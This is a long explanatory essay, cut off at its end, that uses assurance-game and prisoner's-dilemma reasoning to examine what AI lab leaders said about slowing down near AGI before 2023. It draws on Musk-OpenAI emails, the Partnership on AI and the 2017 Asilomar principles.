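# What AI lab leaders said before 2023 about slowing down or collaborating near AGI, and what they did later

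## The laboratories, their leaders and the assurance game

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the companies trying to build it. Before 2023, founders and chief executives in this small field said several times that the last stage before AGI should be more careful or more cooperative than earlier work, or that governments should regulate it. Their laboratories now compete directly for customers, staff and computing power.

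In this section, restraint means deliberately developing AI more slowly, or pausing, so that safety work can catch up. Racing means developing it as fast as possible to stay ahead of rivals. Most remarks in favour of restraint were conditional on what rivals would do or on how near AGI was. There is no agreed test for whether a system counts as AGI, so a promise to slow down near AGI takes effect when the person who made it thinks AGI is near.

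### Three laboratories

DeepMind is the oldest of the three. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in Britain in November 2010, two years after Legg finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research teams, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis was its chief executive until 5 August 2026, when he became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis kept a role in AGI strategy, and told staff at the time that he believed AGI was close.

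OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman is its chief executive. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger-scale research, and in October 2025 turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) received 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. But the Foundation appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time. Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27% at the end of March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). In September 2026 Altman put off a stock market listing until at least 2027. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell,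 2026) reports that he wanted to put safety and alignment first, alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). It is also a public benefit corporation. Willison (2026) compared the legal documents that state its purpose. The first, from 2021, refers to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later ones refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Delaware law permits the directors to weigh that purpose against the stockholders' financial interests. That gives them legal room for an expensive slowdown but doesn't oblige them to choose one.

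Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. The co-founders keep control through one special share held by their company. A preliminary filing projected that the company would have 50.1% of the votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

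The leader who speaks about slowing down may not be the one who decides whether to do it. At Google the decision may belong to Pichai, and at OpenAI to a board that can remove Altman. Ownership and contracts also change a laboratory's incentives. Google owns one laboratory outright and more than an eighth of Anthropic, so it would lose less if Anthropic pulled ahead than it would without that stake. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Anthropic would therefore still owe this money if it paused. Both commitments began in 2026, so leaders speaking before 2023 could not have taken them into account, and a leader could have described his incentives honestly in 2016 and face quite different ones ten years later.

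### How the assurance game works

Rousseau described men hunting a deer. The hunt needs every man at his post, but if a hare runs past one of them, he will go after it. In *The Stag Hunt*, an address on the origins of social cooperation, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) assigned payoffs to a two-hunter version. A hunter who chases a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both hunt the deer, each gets 4, but a man who hunts it alone gets nothing.

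A hunter does best to stay if he is sure his partner will stay, and to leave if he is sure his partner will leave. Both staying and both leaving are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can gain by changing his choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. The second name goes back to the economist Amartya Sen. His *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) discussed an "assurance problem" alongside an "isolation paradox" while working out how much a society ought to save. In an assurance game, each player prefers to show restraint if the others do and to race if they do not.

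Here is the same game with two laboratories, A and B. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are illustrative. Their order makes this an assurance game, and their sizes determine how much trust a lab needs to hold back. Racing is worth 3 against a restrained rival and 2 against another racer, whereas the hare in the original story was worth 3 either way. Skyrms allows this variation and keeps the name, since the tension between risk and mutual benefit is the same.

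Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. If A holds back, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 4p. If A races, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise. Holding back is at least as good when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

The right-hand side simplifies to p + 2, so the condition is 3p ≥ 2, or p ≥ 2/3. This value, the trust threshold, is the lowest probability of a rival's restraint at which restraint is a leader's best choice. A leader who puts that probability at 1/2 should race, because restraint is then worth 2 on average and racing 2.5. So a leader can sincerely prefer that everybody slow down and still rationally choose to race.

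The threshold depends on the payoffs. It equals what a laboratory loses by holding back alone (2 − 0 = 2), divided by the sum of that loss and what it gains by joining a restrained rival instead of racing ahead (4 − 3 = 1), which gives 2/3. If racing ahead of a restrained rival were worth 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 4/5. If mutual racing were more dangerous, and so worth 1 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 1/2. Two leaders who rank the four outcomes identically can therefore act differently because one is more afraid of accidents.

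Mutual restraint also gets harder as the number of parties grows. Skyrms cites David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, and observes that the problem of trust multiplies when success requires everyone. If one racing rival is enough to spoil restraint for the rest, and rivals decide independently, a lab that needs 2/3 confidence that all its rivals will hold back needs about 82% confidence in each of two rivals, 87% in each of three and 92% in each of five.

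### When trust is not enough

Now change one number. Let the laboratory that races against a restrained rival get 5 instead of 3.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The condition for holding back becomes 4p ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 2 and can't be met because a probability can't exceed 1. Racing gives A 5 rather than 4 if B holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if B races, so A does better by racing whatever the value of p. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player prefers racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off with mutual restraint.

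Whether that number is 3 or 5 depends on belief as much as on fact. People will put it higher if they think the first company to reach AGI will gain a large and lasting advantage, and lower if they think a hurried AGI would be as dangerous to its builder as to everyone else, because winning would then be worth little.

Small changes in circumstances can move people from one game to another. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates this with two men in a rowboat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, because a man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles. If they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each will row whatever the other does, which Skyrms calls the Prisoner's Delight. Without the dinner, the same seating can produce a prisoner's dilemma.

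Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round, there is a 60% chance that the two will play again. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then always defects. Over the whole run, two conditional cooperators get 7.5 each on average, while a constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 7 and the conditional cooperator gets 4. Two constant defectors get 5 each. These payoffs make the repeated game a stag hunt, and the trust threshold happens to be 2/3 again. If the chance of another round is below one half, the game stays a prisoner's dilemma.

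Laboratories release new models every few months, so they have many chances to retaliate against a rival that stops cooperating. But a lab leader who expects the first AGI to settle the contest expects no further rounds after it. Fear of retaliation would therefore restrain that leader least near AGI, the stage for which lab leaders recommended restraint.

### Three questions to put to a remark

Suppose a lab leader says something in favour of slowing down. Three questions help to establish which game, if either, the remark describes.

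| Question | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing? | Yes (4 against 2) | Yes (4 against 2) |
| Would the speaker hold back if rivals did? | Yes (4 against 3) | No (4 against 5) |
| Would the speaker hold back alone? | No (0 against 2) | No (0 against 2) |

The two games differ only in the second row. A leader who says "It would be better if we all went more slowly" is answering the first question, and one who says "We can't stop while the others carry on" is answering the third. Players of either game could truthfully say both. "We would stop if they did" is more informative because it answers the second question, but even that may reveal little, since a leader who means to race can easily say it and gains if rivals believe it. A leader who answered yes to the third question would be in neither game, because restraint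 would be best whether or not rivals reciprocated, as it was for the rowers with dinner waiting.

A leader in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to want a law that binds everybody, because a law can change the payoffs when trust cannot. If a regulator penalized racing by 1.5 in the second table, a lone racer would get 3.5 and mutual racers would get 0.5 each. The result would be an assurance game with a trust threshold of 1/2. A leader's call for regulation therefore answers yes to the first question but doesn't settle the second.

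Conduct is similarly ambiguous. Laboratories that race may be in a prisoner's dilemma or in an assurance game with too little trust. Seeing how a leader acted when a rival's restraint was credible would help tell the two apart, but such occasions are rare.

### Three kinds of record

The evidence for what leaders thought comes in three forms, and they are good for different things.

Interviews, talks, blog posts and company charters from the time record the exact words that labs and their leaders used in public, and when they used them. But a chief executive who talks about caution may be addressing regulators or possible recruits as much as rivals.

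Private messages published later were written for a smaller audience and can be franker, though the writer usually wanted something from the recipient. They often come out through a lawsuit or a public quarrel, where each side has an interest in releasing messages that help it. Such a message can be better evidence of the writer's preferences than a speech, but it could not have reassured a rival who never saw it, whereas a public promise might have raised somebody else's p.

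Later recollections are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for what a person believed at the time. Someone who explains in 2026 what he intended in 2016 knows how things turned out and has a reputation to protect. Recollections can still supply motives and describe conversations that nobody recorded at the time. But they date from when they were told, and a story about 2016 that first appears in 2026 can count as a statement from 2016 only if something written that year supports it.

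## 2010 to 2015: early calls for caution and the founding of OpenAI

A year after helping to found DeepMind, Shane Legg thought AGI would probably arrive within about twenty years and might be disastrous. In December 2011 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean of his estimate. Earlier that year, in written answers for *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series*, a blogger's collection of exchanges with AI researchers, he ranked AI as the greatest danger to humanity this century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He thought too few people knew about the risk, but feared that companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race once they learned of it.

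Demis Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by bringing the best AI developers together in a single team with no serious rivals. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes this plan for managing the risks, which is sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so this account is largely a recollection, told long after the plan had failed. It has some support from Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and complained in 2015 and 2016 that DeepMind wanted one mind to rule the world, a hostile description of much the same idea.

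A single team has no rivals, so it can slow down without trusting anyone else to do the same. But everyone outside the team has to trust its members and its owners.

### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to *DeepMind and Google* or $650 million according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. The Spectator also describes a bidding war involving Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk's lawyers say in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) of his lawsuit against OpenAI that he tried to stop the sale because he thought AGI was too dangerous for a company like Google to own. Both accounts may be true, since outbidding Google would have stopped the sale to Google.

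DeepMind's founders attached safety conditions to the company's sale to Google. Google promised an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology, and Hassabis sold on the understanding that Google would not use it for military purposes. He also kept the headquarters in London and had wide freedom over research. 9to5Google quotes him as saying "we are on the first rungs of the ladder" to explain why he was setting up the board while his researchers were still teaching programs to play Atari games.

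DeepMind would not disclose who sat on the board or what it discussed. When a reporter asked in January 2016, Hassabis said only that the company had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well".

Mallaby describes one gathering at SpaceX, which the LessWrong reviewer identifies as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, probably the same body. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there, and both then backed OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed they had used what they heard to "double-cross him". This is Hassabis's side of the story, and Musk already had objections to Google before he helped found OpenAI.

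A secret board might still restrain the company that sets it up, but it can't do much to reassure a competitor, who has no way of knowing whether the board's members have the power to delay anything. In the assurance game, the board could have made DeepMind more cautious without raising anyone else's estimate of p, the probability that DeepMind would hold back. The meeting that outsiders did attend seems to have left the two sides trusting each other less.

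### Musk and Altman ask for regulation

In October 2014, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight of AI, perhaps at both national and international level, to keep people from doing something very foolish. He did not describe what the regulator would do. Musk's lawyers say he also took his concerns to President Obama in 2015.

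Sam Altman was more specific. He was then president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups, and had no AI laboratory of his own. In early March 2015, a date that Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) helps to fix, he published the second of two essays on what he called superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI. He had warned in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical". The sequel proposed that the American government, and every other government, regulate the development of SMI. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, listed five things that the rules should do:

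1. Let governments observe progress. Regulators would look for groups that were training a significant machine intelligence or already getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but could keep their methods secret.
2. Require safeguards against accidents. Beyond some checkpoint, developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let third parties review some of the code. Altman doubted that this would prevent anything except accidental errors.
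3. Build limits into the first SMI. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It should detect other SMIs under development but take no action against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to do this.
4. Give generous research funding to groups that comply, especially those working on safety.
5. Provide a longer-term framework for living with SMI. The most optimistic version he could think of was some kind of merger between people and machines, and he saw no need to settle the matter yet.

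Altman wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because a great deal would depend on the first SMI. He did not ask everybody to slow down. He wanted the rules to slow innovation as little as possible, and he didn't expect "a little bit of regulation" to make American companies lose their lead. Only the safeguards in the second measure would directly delay a careful developer.

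The funding could still change a company's incentives. Suppose a government pays 1.5 to any laboratory that holds back in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory that holds back then gets 5.5 if its rival also holds back and 1.5 if its rival races, while a laboratory that races gets 5 or 2 in the same cases. This produces an assurance game with a trust threshold of 1/2, as would fining racers 1.5. Altman also expected investors and large companies to avoid breaking major laws, so even a modest law could affect which companies got money.

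Deciding who counted as good would have been harder. Altman thought the American government had lost the technology industry's trust, and proposed a new agency for the job. The people he thanked for comments on the drafts included Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"), who would later run Anthropic.

### The plan for a second laboratory

On 25 May 2015, less than three months after the essay, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. He said the project would comply with and "aggressively support" regulation. Musk replied that this was probably worth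 a conversation.

In the first sentence, Altman doubted only that people could stop AI altogether, which is a far stronger form of restraint than slowing its last stage. He still favoured regulation, and he did not say what he would do if Google agreed to go slowly. He thought somebody would build AGI and preferred that it be someone he trusted more than Google. These views fit equally well with an assurance game with very little trust and with a prisoner's dilemma.

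In a second email on 24 June, he said the mission would be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when this wasn't obvious. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

In the same email, Altman discussed an open letter urging the government to regulate AI, which Musk's lawyers say he had asked Musk to help with in early March. By June Altman thought it best to get the laboratory going first and release the letter afterwards, when he suspected more people would support it. This may have been good tactics, but it meant that a public request for rules binding everyone would wait until a new competitor was under way.

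During the autumn Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of the exhibits from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the directors' consent before the laboratory released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Both proposals covered releases, and neither would have limited how fast the laboratory developed AI.

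### The announcement and the emails behind it

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make a financial return. The opening passage of the announcement did not name any competitors.

The founders expressed the same ideals in their emails, so the announcement did not hide a very different purpose. Musk wanted a nonprofit "with a crystal clear focus" on distributing strong AI widely, and Altman did not want AI to be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company.

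It left out the competition with Google. In an email, Musk first proposed the name "Freemind", which he said suggested the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Digital Today also reports this email and calls the name a deliberate counterweight to DeepMind. Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent.

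On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to "kill it". He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but that OpenAI would prevail if it hired the best people. Altman's report of DeepMind's intentions was secondhand, but the two laboratories were competing for researchers from the first day, whatever either intended to do near AGI.

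They also disagreed about what was dangerous. In an interview that the Future of Life Institute reproduces in part, Altman argued that many AIs could contain an occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract one AI vastly more powerful than the rest. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argued that if developers published their work, the most careless person in the world would set the speed of AI research, because that person could always use everything the careful ones had discovered. He considered openness a reasonable protection against concentrated power if progress was slow and AI easy to control, but if a system could improve very suddenly, other AIs might not have time to contain it.

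Hassabis sent that post to Musk on 2 January 2016 and warned that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher OpenAI had hired from Google, replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

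So OpenAI's founders privately accepted part of DeepMind's objection within a month of the launch. They were partly open about this. In March 2016 Brockman prepared an answer for *Wired* saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, though he did not mention recruitment.

### Checking the emails

These emails became public because the founders fell out. Musk's lawyers filed some of them in 2024 to show that Altman had deceived him. OpenAI (2024) published others in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to show that Musk had wanted control. More came out as exhibits at the trial in April and May 2026. The wording of the most important messages is consistent across the published versions. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has a separate transcription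 of the first.

| Message | Court document | Comparison of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Altman to Musk, 25 May 2015, on Google being first | Exhibit 1 to Musk's complaint | Both transcriptions have "If it's going to happen anyway". The complaint drops "anyway". |
| Altman to Musk, 24 June 2015, on the plan for a laboratory | Exhibit 2 to the complaint; trial exhibit 5 | The wording of the mission matches. |
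| Hassabis to Musk, 2 January 2016, on openness | Trial exhibit 516 | The archive hides the sender's name, which Field gives. The archive has "solve the safety problem" and Field has "solve the AI problem". |
| Brockman and Sutskever to Musk and Altman, 20 September 2017, on an AGI dictatorship | Trial exhibit 158 | The passage about dictatorship matches in OpenAI's version, the archive and Field's list. |

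The missing "anyway" slightly weakens the connection between Altman's two thoughts. He was proposing a laboratory because he believed that AI was coming regardless.

Testimony from 2026 needs more caution. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk traced OpenAI to an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. None of the 2015 emails described here mentions that insult. The emails give good support to Musk's other explanation, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that Google had the money, computers and talent and "There was no counterbalance".

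### The fear of an AGI dictatorship

Musk's anxiety about DeepMind grew after the launch. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He thought the chance of DeepMind creating AGI would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and pressed his colleagues to work with more urgency. By December he was telling associates at his company Neuralink that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because the staff did not feel enough urgency.

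In July 2017, Sutskever gave another reason to hurry, which was that AGI might be near. He told Musk and Brockman that within as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that they could wake up to AGI, if they had the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm might take another two to four years. He recommended expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and securing "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

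That summer the founders discussed a for-profit company to pay for this, and Musk wanted to run it. A draft ownership table gave him 51.2% of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman to object to the proposed structure, which they told Musk gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and wrote, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They argued that it therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk said he did not want this, but they pointed out that his intentions might change once the company was making real progress.

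They had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders thought no single person should control AGI. Messages from 2017 support him on this point. In them, Brockman and Sutskever state the principle directly and credit Altman with having "stood his ground" on long-term control while they were willing to ignore the question.

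In their email, the two men reasoned about their friend Musk as they and Musk had reasoned about Hassabis. They did not accuse him of bad intentions, but they thought nobody's present intentions were a reliable guide to what that person would do once AGI was close. If they were right, anyone's promise to be careful near AGI is least reliable when the time comes to keep it.

### What the distrust was about

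Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* rightly treats the correspondence as a record of suspicion, but a leader can suspect a rival of more than one thing. The leader may doubt that the rival will hold back, or may think the rival's victory would be terrible. Both suspicions make racing more attractive, for different reasons.

A founder who doubts that DeepMind will hold back has a low p, which may be below the 2/3 threshold from the first table in the previous section. Suppose he also thinks that AGI in DeepMind's hands would mean dictatorship, so that holding back alone is worth −2 instead of 0. He would then lose 4 by holding back alone, instead of 2, while the gain from holding back when DeepMind does too would still be 1. This raises the threshold to 4/5, so a founder who is 75% sure of DeepMind's restraint would switch from holding back to racing.

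OpenAI's founders wrote much more about DeepMind winning than about DeepMind being reckless. This helps explain why people so worried about AI could start another company to build it. They believed that concentrated control was itself a catastrophe, and that a second laboratory reduced that danger even if it sped up the race. Hassabis, by contrast, saw a second laboratory as a new source of risk, especially one that gave its work away.

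PC Gamer asks whether OpenAI's founders distrusted Hassabis personally or simply did not want Google to control AGI. The answer seems to vary by person and date. Altman named only Google in his May 2015 message, whereas Brockman and Sutskever named "Demis". Hassabis could have tried to win over founders who doubted his character, but to reassure those who feared Google, DeepMind would have needed real independence from its owner, which it later sought and did not get.

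Musk responded by seeking a stronger competitor. On 31 January 2018 he told his colleagues that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that the only paths he could see were to expand OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. In February his adviser Shivon Zilis texted him, urging him to find a way to "slow" Hassabis because she saw little chance of a good future otherwise. She proposed restraining only Hassabis's side, and Musk doubted that he could do so in a meaningful way.

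Brockman's reply to Musk on 31 January comes closest to expressing a preference for holding back. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that they were "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Taken literally, this means he would rather lose in some circumstances. Less than three months later, OpenAI publicly promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. But in the email, Brockman put the remark under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", and described the view as one they needed to communicate. He also asked for custom hardware, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017.

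None of the founders proposed in these messages to ask Hassabis what DeepMind would do if OpenAI agreed to go slowly. The question is worth asking in an assurance game. With the original payoffs and p at 1/2, a laboratory that must guess its rival's choice should race, for an expected payoff of 2.5. If it could learn that choice in advance, it would hold back when its rival did and race otherwise, which raises the expected payoff to 3. In a prisoner's dilemma, the answer would be useless because the laboratory should race either way. The founders' failure to ask is therefore weak evidence against the assurance game, since they may have thought that no answer from a company owned by Google could be trusted.

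## 2016 and 2017: the Asilomar meeting and the principle against racing

In January 2017, OpenAI founders Musk, Altman and Sutskever attended a conference with Hassabis at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, which gave them a good opportunity to ask him about his intentions. The participants agreed on a list of principles, including one against cutting corners on safety to compete. A few months earlier, DeepMind and Google had joined some of their largest competitors in a permanent body for discussing AI.

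### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. OpenAI was not a founder. According to *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016), DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz chaired the partnership, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, represented his company. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) described a nonprofit that would hold open discussions, develop best practices and break down barriers between AI teams at leading companies.

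Members of the Partnership on AI committed to very little. Its *Tenets* are eight statements that members "endeavor to uphold". They include benefiting as many people as possible, making AI robust and reliable, and creating a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among scientists. None concerns the speed of development, and the *Tenets* include no procedure for checking compliance. Fortune (2016) reported that the founders also announced the group did "not intend to lobby government", so it would not press for the kind of law Altman had wanted in 2015.

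The partnership went on to produce useful work, including a database of AI failures in 2020 and, in 2023, guidance on releasing large models safely. But the human rights organisation Access Now resigned in October 2020, writing that it had not found that the partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, so its complaint wasn't about a race to AGI. Still, if the partnership could not change its members' minds about products they were already selling, it would have had trouble persuading them to delay AGI.

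The Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, published for its tenth anniversary in 2026, announces a public tracker and an annual report because responsible AI requires "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". In 2024, 16 organisations, including OpenAI, had already reported on how they applied the partnership's framework for synthetic media. A laboratory deciding whether to trust a rival's restraint would want similar evidence about the rival's safety testing and pace of development.

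### The superintelligence panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held the Asilomar conference from 5 to 8 January 2017. Musk was one of the conference's sponsors. The programme and attendance list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) also include Legg and Suleyman from DeepMind, Dario Amodei from OpenAI, and Larry Page.

On 7 January, Musk and Hassabis joined seven other people on stage to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that can outthink people. The physicist Max Tegmark moderated, and *AI Superintelligence* (Pepping, 2017) lists "How to slow it down" among the topics. The panel began with quick questions. When asked whether superintelligence was possible, the panellists before Musk all said yes, but Musk said "No" and got a laugh, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018).

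The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* is an informal transcript of some of the discussion. The association favours such oversight. The transcript gives the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's name as "Eric Rinolson", and its wording of one of Musk's remarks differs from Metz's, so it is a better guide to what the speakers meant than to their exact words.

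Hassabis called coordination a core problem to work on. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety work because it adds nothing to a system's capability and may even hold it back. He expected coordination to be a big issue worldwide and a hard one where national governments were involved. He suggested that the most capable developers should agree on safety procedures, or perhaps agree that they needed to verify their systems and that this would take three years.

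This shows that he preferred mutual restraint to mutual racing, and suggests that he would have held back if the other leading developers did, though he made no promise. He did not say what would start the three years, or whether developers would stop building more capable systems while they checked the existing ones. In 2022 he spoke more directly about pausing near AGI.

These remarks were public, unlike the emails of 2015 and 2016, so they could have raised a rival's estimate of p. But in September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. This isn't surprising, because an agreement to verify systems for three years would address the fear that DeepMind might be careless, but not the question of who would control the system after DeepMind had checked it.

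Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a well-known book on superintelligence, was less hopeful about agreements. He said it would be great if progress went slowly, but that he found it hard to see how it could, because the advantage of being first was so large. He thought the most promising option was to ensure that whoever got there first had enough of a lead to slow down for a few months during the transition.

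A laboratory six months ahead can spend almost six months on safety and still finish first, as long as its rivals don't speed up. During that time it needs effectively no trust in them, because it loses little by holding back alone. But Hassabis's three years of verification would require either a three-year lead or an agreement.

Bostrom's idea also gives every lab a reason to race beforehand. If two labs both plan to be careful at the end, and both believe that only the leader will have time for that, each will try to pull ahead. They may then reach AGI at about the same time, leaving neither with time to be careful. The single team that Hassabis had once hoped for would have avoided this, but by 2017 there were at least two teams.

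One panellist supported regulation. The transcript does not name him, but he mentions dealing with car and aircraft regulators all the time, which fits Musk better than anyone else on the stage. He called regulators "a bit of a buzz kill", but said that AI, like aircraft, cars, drugs and food, was a danger to the public that needed regulation, and that he expected regulation to come.

Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's openness a year earlier, also attended the conference. His *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) sets out the reasoning about races that interested the political scientists and lawyers there. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to reach it might take over the world, both will probably skip safety testing. This suggests a need for regulation within countries and cooperation between them. But most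 participants were American or European, and they realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

### Twenty-three principles

The Asilomar principles began as a long list of opinions the institute had collected from reports on AI. Its staff looked for overlap, surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups debated the wording, and a final survey measured support for each version. The institute kept 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Alexander thought most of them were "generic platitudes", although he heard that people at other tables had argued over them fiercely.

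The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), called Race Avoidance, reads "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." People sometimes confuse it with the eighteenth, which opposes only an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The twenty-second calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. The twenty-third says that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity "rather than one state or organization".

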